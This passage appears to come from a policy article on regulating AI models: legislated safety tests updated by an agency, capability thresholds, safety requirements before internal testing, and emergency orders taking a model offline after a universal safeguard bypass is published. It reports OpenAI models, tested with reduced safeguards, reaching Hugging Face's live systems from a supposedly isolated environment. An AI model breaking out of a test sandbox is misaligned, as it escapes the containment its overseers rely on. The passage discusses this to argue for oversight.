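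A law takes time to pass, though, and a test written into it could be out of date within months. Congress could avoid this by setting the procedure in law and letting a technical agency such as CAISI update the tests. Large companies might also welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, and Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking such rules. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by applying the rules only to models above a set level of capability.

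Rules about public release would still miss some dangers. Woodward and Rogoyski cite OpenAI models that in July reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing them with reduced safeguards in an environment it thought was isolated. A law that covered only release to customers wouldn't have applied, so developers may need to meet some safety requirements before they run such tests.

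The government would also need a way to act quickly if someone published a universal bypass, since attackers could start using it the same day. An emergency order could take the model offline for, say, a week. To keep it offline longer, officials would have to show an independent reviewer what attackers could do with the bypass that they couldn't do with public models.
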